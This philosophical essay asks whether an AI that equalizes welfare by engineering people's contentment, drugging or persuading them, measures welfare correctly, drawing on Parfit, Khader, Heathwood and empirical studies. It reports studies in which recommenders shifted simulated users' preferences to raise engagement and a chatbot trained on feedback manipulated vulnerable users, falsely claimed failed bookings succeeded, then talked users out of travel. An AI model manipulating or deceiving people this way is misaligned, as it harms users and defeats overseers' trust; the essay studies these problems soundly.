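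Nussbaum added that people who object to paternalism must themselves protect some things from current preferences. If we care about letting people choose their religion, we have to protect that choice even when most of their neighbours would like to abolish it. She also rejected the idea that it is insulting, or colonial, to say that an oppressed group has adapted its preferences to its circumstances. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, wrote that his own people had come to accept British rule as a good servant accepts his place in a country house. He considered recognising this part of the struggle for independence.

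These are good replies to the fear that officials will force people to live in approved ways, but they are less convincing when money is short. Suppose a village can afford either a school or a new temple, and everybody, including the parents, wants the temple. A government that follows Nussbaum's list will probably build the school. Nobody has to attend, but the villagers still go without their temple because someone else thought they needed something different. Nussbaum could reply that the children have interests too, and that they cannot judge what schooling is worth until they have had some. That is a strong argument for a school, but a weaker one for items on the list that affect only adults, who may understand what they are turning down.

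Engineering contentment also overrules people, but they protest less. The villagers who wanted a temple still want it after the government builds the school, and they can vote for a different government. Viktor was angry about the lift until the AI began its evening talks, and he is now unlikely to complain.

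## The case that adapted contentment is real welfare

Viktor is now as content as his neighbours. Some philosophers would argue that he is therefore as well off as they are, however he came to be content. If they are right, an AI that engineers contentment might still act wrongly in many ways, but it would not be mismeasuring welfare.

### Satisfaction, whatever its cause

The simplest argument comes from hedonism. If enjoyment is good for the person who feels it, its source shouldn't matter. We already think this way about suffering. A woman whose anxiety has a chemical cause is no better off than one who is equally anxious about unpaid bills, and a pill that lifts the anxiety would make either of them better off. It would be odd if the cause of a feeling mattered only when the feeling was pleasant.

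In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) described drugs that seem to support this. Patients who take them report that they have the same sensations but no longer dislike them. We would call such drugs effective painkillers. To Parfit this suggested that pain is bad because people dislike it, not the other way round. If so, a doctor can remove what is bad about a pain without changing the sensation. A hedonist could say that the AI did much the same for Viktor when it left the lift broken but took away his distress.

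But the two cases differ in what the person wanted. A patient in pain wants a feeling to stop, and once he no longer minds it he has nothing left to complain about. Viktor wanted to see his friends, and he still doesn't see them. Parfit also mentioned Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think clearly in torment than be happy and confused. If only the pleasantness of an experience matters, Freud chose badly for himself. Parfit's "preference-hedonism" avoids this conclusion by ranking experiences by the person's own preferences. But it still counts only states of mind, so it implies that nothing is wrong in Viktor's case now that he prefers the state he is in.

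### Adapting for good reasons

Bruckner defends adaptive preferences without relying on hedonism. A student who fails to get into medical school might train as a physiotherapist and, ten years later, not want to change places with a doctor. Her wants have adjusted to her options, but few people would call her irrational or think her satisfaction is fake. Bruckner thinks our preferences ordinarily give us some reason to act on them, and that we should presume the same of adaptive preferences. Whether an adaptive preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it.

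Bruckner also pointed out a confusion in the fable. As people usually tell it, the fox goes wrong by coming to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour. If he had simply come to care less for sweet grapes, he would have made no mistake about them. Bruckner also resisted the view, which some philosophers would still hold, that a person who sets her aims very low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life.

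He admitted that he had not settled what kind of reflection a person's appraisal requires. Accepting any reflection makes the test too easy, because people can think about their preferences and still endorse circular ones. Requiring full information about every alternative asks far too much. This open question matters here because Felix, after his treatment, could think carefully about plain food and sincerely approve of liking it.

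Harriet Baber doubts that the standard examples show adapted preferences at all. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she distinguishes desiring something from preferring it. A poor woman may rank better conditions above her own without longing for them. Jayamma at the brick kiln, for example, may never have longed for a man's wages, but she would presumably have taken them if offered. In that case she has an unsatisfied preference, and someone who thinks welfare is preference satisfaction can explain why she is badly off. Baber has also argued that people who do acquire a taste for bad conditions are typically better off having it satisfied, and that they are harmed by being unable to get something they would like more.

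This reply has some force against Nussbaum. The malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water only after a government programme raised their awareness, but they may have preferred it all along without thinking to ask. Baber's distinction would also apply to an AI that only stopped people longing for things. It would not apply to an AI that could reshape their preferences too. If the treated Felix turns down a free bottle of Burgundy because he likes Nora's soup better, he has no hidden preference left for Baber to point to.

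### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Suppose a man who has used a wheelchair for twenty years tells a doctor that his life is as good as anyone's, and the doctor ignores him because he thinks the man has merely adapted. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) warned against using the label "adaptive preference" to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes’ The Minority Body*, Barnes later wrote a book defending the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which does not by itself make a person worse off.

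The doctor's reasoning risks being circular. He discounts what the man says because he takes him to be deprived, but whether the man is deprived is what they disagree about. He could use the same reasoning to dismiss any satisfied person whose life he would not want. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and one on well-being, would both rule out blanket claims of this kind.

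None of this proves that the man is right. Barnes quoted two legal scholars who say that people who become disabled typically lose little or no enjoyment of life in the long run. Hiller reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that this is probably untrue. But a doctor who wants to overrule his patient needs evidence that the patient's life is going badly, and the fact that the patient has adapted does not provide it.

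The philosopher Jessica Begon thinks much of this quarrel comes from using one term for two things. A person's preference may be a poor guide to how well off she is, or only to what she is owed. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) calls these "well-being" and "justice" adaptive preferences. The town may owe the man in the wheelchair ramps even if he knows that his life is good, and we can say so without calling him irrational or deluded.

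Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Two cases make this plausible. One woman puts up with a violent husband because she has given up hope of anything else. Another could easily leave but stays because she read a novel that made suffering seem noble. Only the first has adapted to her options, yet most people would worry about both, and for much the same reasons. If Dorsey is right, we need to show not only that the AI has given Felix something like an adaptive preference, but also what is wrong with that preference.

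### A craving made to be satisfied

Parfit imagined telling someone that he was about to improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become painful if she had to wait more than an hour. She would always have plenty of the drug, and would otherwise live as before.

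Parfit used the case against what he called summative theories, which weight a person's desires by strength, add the satisfied ones and subtract the unsatisfied ones. Suppose that each day her satisfied morning craving counts for 10 and her weaker wish not to be an addict counts for 2 against. Over a year she gains 3,650 and loses 730, so on a summative theory the drug has made her better off by 2,920. Parfit found this implausible, and thought one need not be a hedonist to agree.

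An AI that measured welfare by such a sum could make Felix equal to Nora without spending any money, giving him Burgundy or changing his love of it. Say Nora scores 20 a day and Felix, who longs for the wine, scores -10. The AI could give him a craving of strength 30 to touch the kitchen tap each morning. He would touch it, and his score would rise to 20.

Parfit showed that we can't simply ignore any desire a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop, but would rather not have that want, because the sensation would not hurt if he didn't dislike it. If his want didn't count, the pain could not be bad for him. Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or part of it considered as a whole. The addict would globally prefer not to be addicted, both before and after the first injection, so on this view the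 drug does her no good. Felix would presumably feel the same about the tap.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, argues that Parfit's addiction case fails. It is hard to imagine wanting something intensely, knowing that it is happening, still wanting it while it happens, and getting no pleasure from it. It is especially hard for Parfit, whose own theory counts an experience as pleasant if the person having it wants it. If the injections are pleasant, the drug resembles a harmless food that a friend introduces you to and you then crave and eat every day. Heathwood adds that the word "addiction" makes us expect harm, though Parfit stipulates that there is hardly any. He compares the addict's wish to be cured with an aversion to innocent pleasures that somebody has because of a religious upbringing. It would be best for her to lose the aversion,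 but if it remains, she should enjoy the pleasures despite it.

Heathwood may be right about the injections if they are enjoyable. But some real cravings seem closer to what Parfit had in mind. A man who checks the stove eleven times before leaving the house badly wants to check it, and he may get only a few seconds' relief from doing so. Giving someone that compulsion and the means to satisfy it would not seem to do her good. So a desire theorist has some reason not to count a desire that somebody created only so that it could be satisfied.

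Parfit's remedy works because the addict never comes to welcome her addiction, but a capable AI could make her welcome it. Heathwood's own example is closer to this. An eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. If you accept, you can never go back to your old life. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. The pill works so well that the new life will satisfy far more of your desires than your present life would.

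Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting the pill. He says he would refuse it himself and doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open why. He judges each life by the desires a person would have while living it. He finds two faults with the alternative, which judges both lives by the person's actual desires. It implies that a woman who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if she did, would be better off with her usual dull dinner. Its verdict also changes if someone takes the pill, because her actual desires are then the new ones, and the life that would have been worse for her had she refused is now better. An AI that judged lives by actual desires could therefore make its own verdict true by changing those desires.

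*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, takes the other side. It imagines a similar pill for a happy person with a fulfilling life, which would make her abandon her career and the people she loves but raise her lifetime satisfaction. If she would rather not take it because she wants to honour her attachments, taking it could be worse for her. Treating her husband as one source of satisfaction among others does seem too quick. But an attachment isn't always worth keeping, and most people would hope that a friend in love with a swindler would get over him.

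### Which adaptations are defective?

Elster judges a preference by how it came about. As LibreTexts points out, his notion of adaptive preference refers only to a psychological process and involves no objective idea of well-being, so he can criticize the fox's preference without claiming to know that grapes are good for foxes. But, as Nussbaum saw, this approach also leads him to cast suspicion on many harmless preferences.

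Other philosophers say that a preference is defective when the person lacks autonomy, so that the preference isn't really her own. On procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how she formed or examined the preference, whatever it is for. On substantive accounts, it also depends on what she wants, so she could not, for instance, autonomously want to be somebody's servant.

Serene Khader, whose main concern is development work with deprived women, rejected both accounts in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She considered three procedural theories and found each one implausible, useless to development workers or morally objectionable. She thought substantive theories would encourage objectionable ways of changing people's preferences. Her worry is understandable, since an aid worker who has decided that a woman's wishes aren't her own has less reason to listen to them.

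Khader's own account is mainly about what people prefer. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably change it if she thought it over and conditions improved. The definition depends on what basic flourishing includes, which Khader wanted outsiders to work out with the people concerned. It fits the preferences of a woman who eats last and least because that is her family's custom. It fits preferences engineered by an AI less well, because if the AI made a preference so firm that neither reflection nor better conditions could change it, the preference would no longer meet the last condition.

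### Four contented people

Rosa has been poor all her life. She is often hungry and has an untreated cough, but she long ago stopped expecting anything else and is fairly cheerful. Clara, an accountant, gave away most of her possessions and spent two years teaching herself to enjoy a small flat and simple meals. After nine years of severe nerve pain, Owen asked his doctor for one of the drugs that Parfit described, and the pain no longer bothers him. Felix loved Burgundy until the AI drugged him without asking, and he now looks forward to plain food. All four sincerely rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10.

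In the table, "yes" means that a person's contentment passes the test for real welfare.

| Test | Rosa | Clara | Owen | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels satisfied | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Approves of the present preference on reflection | probably | yes | yes | yes |
| Would turn down the alternative if it were on offer | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Did not adjust unconsciously to a lack of options | no | yes | yes | yes |
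| Has preferences consistent with basic flourishing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Chose the change | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wanted the change beforehand | had no earlier view | yes | yes | no |

Hedonism treats all four alike, and Bruckner's test probably does too. Baber, Elster and Khader would each treat Rosa differently from the others, for different reasons. Baber would say Rosa would take regular meals and a doctor if she could get them. If she would turn these down even then, only Elster's and Khader's tests would still count against her contentment.

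Felix passes all three tests. He doesn't secretly prefer Burgundy. He didn't adjust unconsciously to a lack of options, since the AI changed him on purpose. And there is nothing wrong with plain food and a library card, which have always been enough for Nora. Viktor might well fail Khader's test, because he has lost his friends and never goes outdoors. The AI could avoid this problem by giving people only modest tastes that healthy and sociable people already have.

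That leaves the last two tests. Felix never agreed to the treatment, but this doesn't show that his contentment isn't real, because people can benefit from things they didn't consent to. Suppose Owen had refused his drug because he didn't trust the doctor, and a nurse had slipped it into his tea. She would have wronged him badly, but his pain would still be gone, and it is very hard to believe that he would be no better off than when he was lying awake with it.

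The person's earlier desires are a better test. Owen had wanted to be free of pain for nine years, even if he didn't want this drug, so the nurse gave him something he already cared about. The AI took away something Felix cared about and replaced it with something he had never asked for, so a desire theorist might count Owen's relief in full and still hesitate over Felix.

Heathwood's diner had no wish for the food she would have loved, though, so the test can't be right as it stands. It also can't be applied to Rosa, who never had an earlier view. Perhaps it matters that the diner gains a new pleasure and gives up nothing, while Felix loses a love that he would have fought to keep. That difference seems to be the most a desire theorist can cite against Felix's contentment. It gives her some reason to mark down his 8 out of 10, but no obvious way to decide by how much, and a hedonist has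 no reason to mark it down at all.

### False welfare and wrongful means

People who object to what the AI did to Felix may think that his contentment isn't welfare, or is worth less than it appears to be. Or they may think that it is welfare, but that the AI wronged him to produce it. Only the objection about wrongful means applies to the nurse who drugs Owen's tea.

The complaint about false welfare can also apply by itself. Suppose Viktor had begged the AI to help him stop missing chess, knowing exactly what it would do. The AI would not have wronged him by agreeing, or at least not in the way it wronged Felix. But Parfit suggested that what is good for people might be a composite of being engaged in worthwhile activities and strongly wanting to be. On that view, pleasure in many other things has no value. Someone who accepts it could say that Viktor's contentment with an empty room is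 worth very little to him, even though he asked for it.

Parfit's list of things that might be objectively bad for people brings the complaints closer together, because it includes being manipulated and deprived of liberty. If manipulation is bad for Felix whether or not he minds, then the AI lowered his welfare in one respect by raising his satisfaction. An AI that counts only enjoyment or satisfied preferences would miss that loss. But Felix's enjoyment would still be real, and enough of it might outweigh the loss.

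Only the complaint about false welfare is an objection to how the AI measures welfare. If the problem is that the AI used wrongful means, its designers can forbid it to change people without their consent and keep the same measure, just as a hospital can dismiss the nurse without changing Owen's pain score. Begon's distinction allows for a further objection, that Felix's welfare is real but is not what equality requires. Someone who raises this objection can agree that the AI measured welfare correctly, but thinks its designers told it to equalize the wrong thing.

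A hedonist can therefore be appalled by what the AI did to Felix and want it switched off, but she must still accept that he is now as well off as Nora.

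## Whether desires can in fact be changed cheaply

In every case so far, we have assumed that the AI's treatment works. Felix stops caring about Burgundy, Viktor stops missing chess, and 10 units of persuasion or drugs cut what Ben needs by three quarters. There is some evidence about how realistic this is, but much of it concerns things that are easier to change than contentment.

Suppose Felix reads an article claiming that Burgundy is overpriced, and believes it. He might then buy less of it, which is a change in behaviour, or say in a survey that he would rather have beer, which is a change in stated preference. He could do both and still feel deprived at every dinner. Ben's requirement falls from 4 units to 1 only if he is as satisfied with 1 as he used to be with 4. To check this, a hedonist would ask how he feels, and a desire theorist would ask what he would take if he could have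 anything.

### Getting used to things

Hedonic adaptation is people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. If adaptation were always complete, the AI would have very little to do, because Felix would get over losing his Burgundy and Viktor would get over losing his chess without its help.

The most famous study of this is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes with 22 who had not, and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. Brickman and colleagues suggested that ordinary pleasures seem dull next to a big win, and that winners also get used to the new pleasures their money buys.

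The study is far too weak to prove that we adapt to almost anything, though people often cite it as proof. With 22 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is large. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48% of the winners did not respond, and the accident victims were all full-time patients at a rehabilitation institute. Brickman and colleagues also compared different people at one time, so they could not observe anyone adapting. The accident victims rated themselves as less happy than the controls, which popular accounts tend to leave out.

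Panel studies are better evidence because they question the same people year after year. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two national panels to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled during the surveys. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterward. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in British data in 2008, but still only about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. If a man's satisfaction fell from 7 out of 10 to 5, for example, it would recover to between 5.6 and 6.

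Hiller's later review of the research on disability supports the same conclusion. People adapt, but often only partly, and more to some changes than to others. An AI trying to make everyone content with less could not simply wait for them to adapt. The effects of its own interventions might also fade, because if people get used to winning the lottery, they may also get used to an artificially good mood.

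These panel surveys measured how satisfied people were, and a person can become more satisfied without any of their desires weakening. A man who has recovered half his former satisfaction may still want to walk as much as he ever did. The surveys are therefore more informative for a hedonist than for a desire theorist.

### Systems trained on simulated people

The first evidence about AI systems came from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied simulated users of a recommender, software that chooses what to show people online. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle. At each step, the recommender offers several items and the user picks one. She engages more the closer the item is to her current preference, and her preference can then move.

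They trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the next step and another to maximize it over the long run. They scored the results by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A third recommender also planned ahead, but its training gave equal weight to all three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
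|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long run | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Plans for the long run, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead for engagement alone moved users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. It got the highest engagement, but what users received had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

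This shows that a system can find and use a way of making people easier to satisfy, if one exists. It can't show that real people can be changed this way, because the simulation assumed that its users could be. Carroll and colleagues based those users on an economic model in which people choose more convenient preferences, weighing what they expect to get against what they want now, so every user was a bit like Elster's fox. They also acknowledged choosing a set-up in which a system would act on its incentive to change preferences.

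Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users were tempted by drugs or theft and approved when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to identify them from details of their background and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this difference in treatment.

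Most of this behaviour exploited wants that the simulated users already had. The booking experiment comes closer to preference engineering. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. Users tend to react badly if the chatbot mentions the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the false claims. But the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead, asking, for example, whether they were sure about New York in such weather. Since it couldn't supply the ticket, it tried to weaken the desire for one, much as Viktor's AI did with the lift.

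These users were also simulated, so no real person missed a flight. Williams and colleagues also found training unstable when they tried to reward the model over as many as ten steps, so they did not show a chatbot slowly reshaping someone over months. But their experiment suggests that an AI that equalizes welfare may not need to change most people. If treatment takes little effort only for the few who are easily led, the AI has reason to find them and treat them first.

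### What one conversation can do

Real people's answers shift even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, AAAI 2026). They analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard.

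Some of these changes may have been second thoughts and others the result of tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. Judgments about strangers' kidneys are also very different from a desire for Burgundy. Still, the study suggests that if an AI talks to Felix on Monday and he answers a question about wine differently on Friday, he might have done so anyway. Researchers need a comparison group to find out what the AI contributed.

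*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Several leading AI models, taken together, moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

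The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When held to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Opinion moved more when a persuader made more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

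That matters for Russell's distinction between updating a preference and merely changing it, because a false belief about cheap wine gives Ben no reason to trust his later preference over his earlier one. Facts may also do little to change what people enjoy. The AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation. Tom, who dislikes beans, could read that many claims about beans in a quarter of an hour and be convinced that beans are good for him, but enjoy them no more than before.

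A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away real money is better evidence than a survey answer, but it doesn't show that the donors wanted money any less than before.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the policy experiments rated the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it is striking that a single 14-minute chat still had any effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first,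 Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of the earlier conversation. They had not preregistered this follow-up by publishing a plan for it in advance.

If Ben's treatment faded at that rate, the resources he needs for each unit of welfare would drop from 4 units to 1, then climb back to about 3.6 within ten months. With 100 units a year to share, he and Ana could then each have a welfare of about 22, compared with 20 without treatment and 50 if the change lasted. The AI could keep talking to him, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. A change in a policy opinion may also fade at a different rate than a change in taste.

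### Company and comfort

Viktor wanted company as well as chess, and there is evidence on whether an AI can make people want less company from each other. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both.

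The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both changes are small, at about 0.12 of a standard deviation. The trial also randomly assigned people to different topics. Among those who talked about personal matters, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those who talked about impersonal things, neither share changed much. So the change in preferences probably came from the personal conversations, and not just from a month of using the software.

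This is the closest any of these studies comes to reducing the resources needed to satisfy a want. A friend has to find the time to listen, while a chatbot is available at any hour for almost nothing. But after a month of personal conversations, more than seven in ten people still said they would choose a human. Shi and colleagues did not observe whom people turned to afterwards.

Their laboratory experiments show why stated preference and satisfaction need separate measures. In two of them, 944 people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Those who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation better than those who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not find the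 conversation more enjoyable or more empathetic. Yet they too became more likely to choose an AI next time. Overall, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

A person can therefore move towards the cheaper option without getting much more out of it, and might even end up worse off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, because these users had less contact with other people. The study was observational, so something else may explain both the companionship and the lower well-being. But if the chatbots were responsible, they changed what people did without making them content, which would not help an AI trying to equalize welfare.

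There is better evidence that a chatbot can lift someone's mood directly. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a past relationship. It reports a sustained reduction in distress, with a follow-up after seven days. Of the 94 people who used the chatbot and completed the survey after the session, 61.7% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of 109 people in a control group who only answered survey questions. The chatbot improved people's feelings without changing their circumstances. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, students with access to a well-being app felt calmer, and the app seemed to keep some of their other good moods from declining. Its effects were mainly on positive feelings.

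A hedonist should take these two studies more seriously than the persuasion experiments, because these two measured how people felt. But most people get over a breakup eventually, and the chatbot may only have sped up their recovery. A student who feels calmer may want just as much from life as before. Neither study tested whether people could be as happy as others on a permanently smaller share.

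### A trial with broken lifts

Suppose a researcher finds 300 people in Viktor's position, living on upper floors with broken lifts. She has the lifts repaired for 100 of them. An AI talks to another 100 every evening for a month, trying to make them happy at home, and the last 100 get neither. She records everyone's mood at random moments of the day so that she doesn't have to rely on whether they say they are satisfied when asked. If the second group becomes as happy as the first, the AI has succeeded, at least for a while.

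She would then have to stop the conversations and keep measuring. Seven days is too short, and a year might barely be enough, since the effect on policy opinions shrank by about six sevenths in ten months. At the end of the year she could repair everybody's lift and see who goes out. If the people the AI had talked to went straight to the café, they had wanted to go all along, and the AI had only made waiting more bearable. That would disappoint a desire theorist more than a hedonist. If they stayed at home, their preferences had probably changed, though she would need to check that they were not too unfit or depressed to leave.

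The researcher would have to ask about things besides the café. *Constructive Alignment* separates short-term wants from practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and basic values. It cites research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Conversation, too, may mostly change preferences of that kind. Viktor might easily lose his taste for café coffee and still want to see his oldest friend or go to his daughter's wedding. Miriam's commitment to her dying language would presumably be even harder to change. Someone who stops wanting one expensive thing may also start wanting another, as Felix would if he gave up Burgundy and took up sailing, so changing a desire may not save the AI anything.

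An average could mislead her too. Suppose the evening talks leave 90 people as they were and make another 10 completely content to stay indoors. The average change would look small, but an AI that knew who the 10 were could leave their lifts broken and repair the rest.

Changing a desire may well be cheaper than satisfying it. Repairing Viktor's lift would cost 40,000. If an evening's conversation costs 1, the AI could talk to him every night for 109 years before spending as much. Other treatments might have to last longer to save anything. Treating Ben saved 60 units a year, so a 10-unit treatment that he needed every two months would use up the entire saving.

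No study described here made anyone lastingly content with a smaller share, and none of those with real people tried to. The studies show that current systems can change opinions, small donations and stated preferences, usually by modest amounts, and that some can make people feel better for a while. These effects fall well short of what the AI does to Felix. But the studies don't show that a more capable system would fail, because nearly all the experiments with real people used short conversations or an app, and none tested the drugs and brain surgery that Russell mentioned.

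An ethics committee would probably not let a researcher keep 200 people upstairs for a year to see whether half of them could learn not to mind being confined there. The evidence may have to come from products that people already talk to every evening, but a fair comparison group is much harder to find among their users.

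## Whether counting only some preferences solves the problem

Suppose cheap and lasting treatments do arrive. The designers of a welfare-equalizing AI could still measure welfare by preference satisfaction but refuse to count preferences that the AI itself produced. Felix's new love of plain food would then not count, so the AI would have no reason to create it. The designers would need a rule for deciding which of Felix's preferences count, and it would also have to work for Rosa, who is poor, often hungry and fairly cheerful, and whose low expectations nobody produced on purpose.

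### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind by working out what an AI would do under each in a few invented cases. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist. In another, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI could push him into it, but he would hate the life once he had it. In a third, Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she starts exercising, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired.

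The table gives the results for an AI that meets Bob before he believes in any conspiracies, Diana while she is tired, and Derek while he is still ambitious. The AI plans many steps ahead except under the myopic rule.

| Rule | Whose preferences count | Converts Bob and nudges Diana? | Makes Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at each moment | yes | no |
| Final | the person's at the end | yes | yes, until the last step |
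| Initial | the person's at the start | no | yes |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the AI | no | yes |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | no | no |
| Myopic | the person's now, looking one step ahead | no | yes |
| Privileged | one set that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
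| ParetoUD | every set the person could come to have | no | no |

Under the real-time rule, the AI converts Bob because his later approval outweighs his first objection. The final rule lets people judge an experience at the end, when they often understand it better, but it is worse because the AI can choose which version of them does the judging. Under this rule, even an AI that acted only once would convert Bob. An AI that acted repeatedly would push Derek to write until the last step and then stop, so that he again wants to be a poet when he looks back. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles the final rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering them.

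The natural-shifts rule lets people grow out of their preferences. If Ben would have lost interest in wine by himself, the AI can stop paying for it. But the rule gives no credit for helping someone want better things than she otherwise would. Derek also still ends up as a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. The constrained rule forbids the AI to alter the course of a person's preferences at all, which leaves the AI with nothing to do in most of the cases.

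A myopic AI cannot plan to make people easier to satisfy later, but it can still do so by accident. It might serve misleading headlines because people click on them now, even though they trust it less afterwards. Similarly, an AI that talked to Viktor every evening only because he enjoyed that evening's conversation might gradually weaken his wish to see his friends.

The privileged rule works well if the designers choose the right preferences, but it doesn't help them choose. One version of the rule is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be.

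Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule, ParetoUD, as a cautious alternative. The AI may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Bob as he is now would veto his conversion and tired Diana would veto the nudges, so the AI leaves both alone.

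Even a change that every version of a person approves of can have odd results. In another of their cases, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, so he rates his situation at -1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to being left alone, so the rule allows it, even though the anxious Charlie rates his new situation at -5.

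Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow influence that people would object to or are so risk-averse that the AI can do very little. They accept that readers may judge some of the cases differently, and invented cases can show that a rule sometimes fails but not how often. The cases of Bob and Diana are the strongest evidence because their numbers have the same structure, so anyone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone but get Diana to exercise has to draw on what they know about conspiracy theories and exercise. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wants change.

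ParetoUD is designed for an AI that serves one person, and it has a further problem when the aim is equality. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 50 units if the AI does nothing, which gives her a welfare of 50 and him 12.5. Ben can veto treatment, since by his original preferences the 45 units he would have afterwards are worth only 11.25. But if every version of everyone has a veto, Ana can also block any transfer to Ben, so the rule would protect his tastes but leave him with a quarter of her welfare.

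### Keeping the preferences people started with

Scoring by initial preferences is the simplest way to stop an AI from getting credit for what it did to Felix, because he would still be scored as a man who loves Burgundy and has none. It works much less well for people whose preferences were already a problem when the AI arrived.

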